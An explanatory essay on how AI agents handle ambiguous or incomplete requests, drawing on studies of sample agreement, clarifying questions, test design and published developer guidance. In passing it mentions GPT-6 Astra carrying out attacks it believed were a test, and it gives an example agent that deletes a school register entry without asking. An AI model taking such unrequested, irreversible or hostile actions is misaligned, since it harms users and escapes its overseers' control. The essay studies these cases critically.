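An example clears up an ambiguity only if the competing readings give different answers to it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses a programming exercise that calls for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. Suppose the exercise had included the list 3, "a", 5 with the answer 5. Both readings give 5, so the example would not have helped. If the list had also contained 7.5, the answer 5 would have ruled out the model's reading.

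The exercise comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. When researchers made MBPP's descriptions ambiguous, Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-try success rate fell by 35.7 percentage points. It fell by only 5.0 points on underspecified versions of HumanEval, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. The collections differ in other ways too, so the samples may explain only part of the gap.

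The four examples in the toxicity study were chosen at random, which may be why they helped so little, since few of them would have been cases on which the definitions disagree. OpenAI instead fills its rulebook with hard cases near the boundary of a rule, and usually shows both an acceptable and an unacceptable reply. The drawback is that a writer must already know about an ambiguity to choose an example that settles it.

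A test suite should accept two correct solutions that work in different ways, which is hard to ensure when the person writing it has only one in mind. In the directory-permissions task by Huang and colleagues, the agent had to use five particular tools and finish with a validation step. Setting the right permissions some other way didn't count as completion. This is fair if the request prescribes the steps, but the grader applied the same rule to the weaker versions of the request. A test that checked only the final permissions would have allowed other methods.

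It helps if someone who hasn't seen the reference solution writes the tests or checks them against the request, as reviewers check a formal mathematical statement against the original problem. This takes a second person's time, and they may share the author's habits.

### Why agreement can mislead

Running the same programming request several times is a popular way to find unnoticed ambiguities. If the resulting programs behave differently, the request may well have more than one reading. Some systems use these differences to decide when to ask a clarifying question, and so treat agreement as a sign that the request is clear.

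Richter and Papadakis tested that inference on three models. Each model wrote ten programs for every exercise, and the researchers compared how the programs behaved on the same inputs. On MBPP descriptions that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of the exercises. In 23% to 55% of the exercises, they behaved identically and failed the tests. With the original descriptions, this still happened in at least 10% of exercises.

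Ten samples from one model show how strongly that model favours a reading, not how ten different readers would interpret the task. If a model follows its preferred reading 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) that all ten samples will follow it, however reasonable the other reading is.

More samples help, but slowly. If each sample has probability *p* of giving a different result, the probability that all *k* samples miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. After ten samples that agree, *p* could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for MBPP's 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sampling also can't reveal a reading that the model never adopts.

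The researchers call these shared failures "incorrect", but they mean that the programs failed the benchmark's tests. Many are probably contested failures. For example, the largest number in a list is a good answer to a request for its maximum value. Other shared failures may be due more to difficulty than to ambiguity. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, models agreed on failing programs for 18% to 32% of the original problems, and making the descriptions less specific hardly changed that share. Agreement therefore doesn't show that a task was clear, since models may all misread it in the same way or all be unable to do it.

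A system that asks questions only when samples disagree will miss many of the requests that need clarification. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, such a system raised success on the ambiguous MBPP exercises from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% the model achieved with the original descriptions. In 23% of the exercises, the samples agreed on a wrong program from the start, so the system never asked a question.

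### Letting the model ask

Another approach is to let the agent decide when to ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this on long tasks, where an interruption costs more than it does in a chat. They began by having a language model pick out phrases that someone could remove from a clear request. It rated each phrase from 0 to 1 for how badly the task needed it (*criticality*) and how easily an agent could guess it (*guessability*). The priority of a phrase was

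criticality × (1 − guessability)

An essential file name scores 1 if nobody could guess it and 0.5 if an agent might guess it from the folder. The researchers removed one or two phrases from each request, had agents attempt the shortened requests several times, and classified each one by the outcomes.

| What happened in the trials | Category |
|---|---|
| Every attempt failed | outcome-critical |
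| Some attempts succeeded, but the end results varied | divergent |
| Every attempt reached the same successful result | benign |
| Every attempt reached the same unsuccessful result, which a judge model considered a valid answer to a different task | new task (discarded) |

Removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. Discarding such a case makes sense because the agent has no reason to ask anything.

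Sorting requests by what agents do with them is more informative than asking a model whether they look ambiguous, because it shows whether the missing phrase matters. But the last category could also remove requests that an agent always interprets in the same reasonable but unintended way, as Claude did with the mixed list. The agent would especially need to ask the user a question in those cases, because repeated attempts wouldn't reveal the misreading. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers missing information but not requests with several valid interpretations.

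The agents could then ask a simulated user questions. This user knew what was missing and answered only questions about that. The table shows results for 100 altered requests from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. An agent was counted as successful if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Original request | Altered request, no questions | Altered request, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
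|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The 100% scores arise because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and one other model could already do. Asking questions recovered more than half of the lost success for three of the models in the table, and a little under half for Gemini 3 Flash. The gains were less consistent on coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing, but it had the highest score without questions, at 79%.

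To see how agents weigh the burden of asking a question, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. When the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, and its average task progress rose by 16.7 points. When the user was a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and progress rose by 25.6 points. The 142 additional questions therefore added less than half as much progress per question as the first 124. Whether they were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time and how serious a mistake would be, and the experiment assigned a value to neither.

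Many questions also had faults. A judge model found that the most common was packing several questions into one. Among attempts that included a question, the judge flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's and too little clarification in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether vague or missing information is worse. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident mistakes, whereas agents may notice a complete gap and ask about it. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, missing information did more damage than ambiguous information. The difference probably comes from whether anyone answers the agent's questions. Without answers, 12.5% of runs with a missing goal passed both checks, compared with 25.0% of runs with an ambiguous one. When the researchers estimated the effect of answers, the rates were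 36.6% for a missing goal and 31.6% for an ambiguous one. A vague instruction is more dangerous than a missing one when the user is available, because the agent is less likely to notice that it needs to ask.

The software around a model, called its harness, also affects how often the model asks for clarification. On the weaker requests, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. If a model never asks, its harness may be part of the reason.

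### What developers tell models to do

When a request leaves something open, the developer's general instructions determine what the model should do by default. OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind a request as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

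The rules are stricter for agents. The agent and the user should share an understanding of what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable, and when it has to stop for approval. The agent may not go beyond this, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. It should also prefer actions it can undo. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help clearing out old emails. In the approved reply, the agent offers to archive promotional emails instead of deleting them, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

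These rules partly make up for missing constraints. An agent that uses only the access it needs will avoid some protected files even if nobody has mentioned them. But this works only if the agent can tell that it doesn't need a file, which was difficult in the meeting task once the tool descriptions had changed.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions.

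Suppose a school secretary tells an agent, "Put the register in alphabetical order and delete the duplicates." Ben Moss appears twice, with different addresses. The entries could be one boy with two homes, or two boys with the same name. Three agents handle the request differently:

- The first sorts by surname, says so, and shows the secretary both entries before deleting anything. It does well by either developer's rules.
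- The second does nothing until the secretary has told it whether to sort by surname and which entry to delete. The question about the entries is sensible. By OpenAI's rules, the question about sorting is probably unnecessary, because surname order is a safe guess for a register and easy to reverse. Anthropic's wording is kinder to this agent if the order counts as genuinely ambiguous.
- The third deletes one of the entries without asking. It falls short by both sets of rules, even if the entry turns out to be a duplicate.

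The disagreement over the second agent is small, and depends on how much doubt it takes to make an ambiguity genuine. A benchmark could easily produce a larger disagreement if its simulated secretary never replied, because a grader like the one used by Huang and colleagues would mark the first agent's task as incomplete and could pass the third.

OpenAI and Anthropic take similar views of suspected tests. OpenAI tells models to act as if side effects will be real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, so GPT-6 Astra's correct belief that its results were fabricated would not excuse its attacks.

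Published rules like these give critics a standard that existed before the output did. OpenAI similarly argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. It also expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models grow more capable and act more independently. But the rules describe the company's aims, and it acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow them.

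The rules also change, so a fair verdict should use the version that applied when the model acted. The rules above date from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update matters for requests such as the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles.
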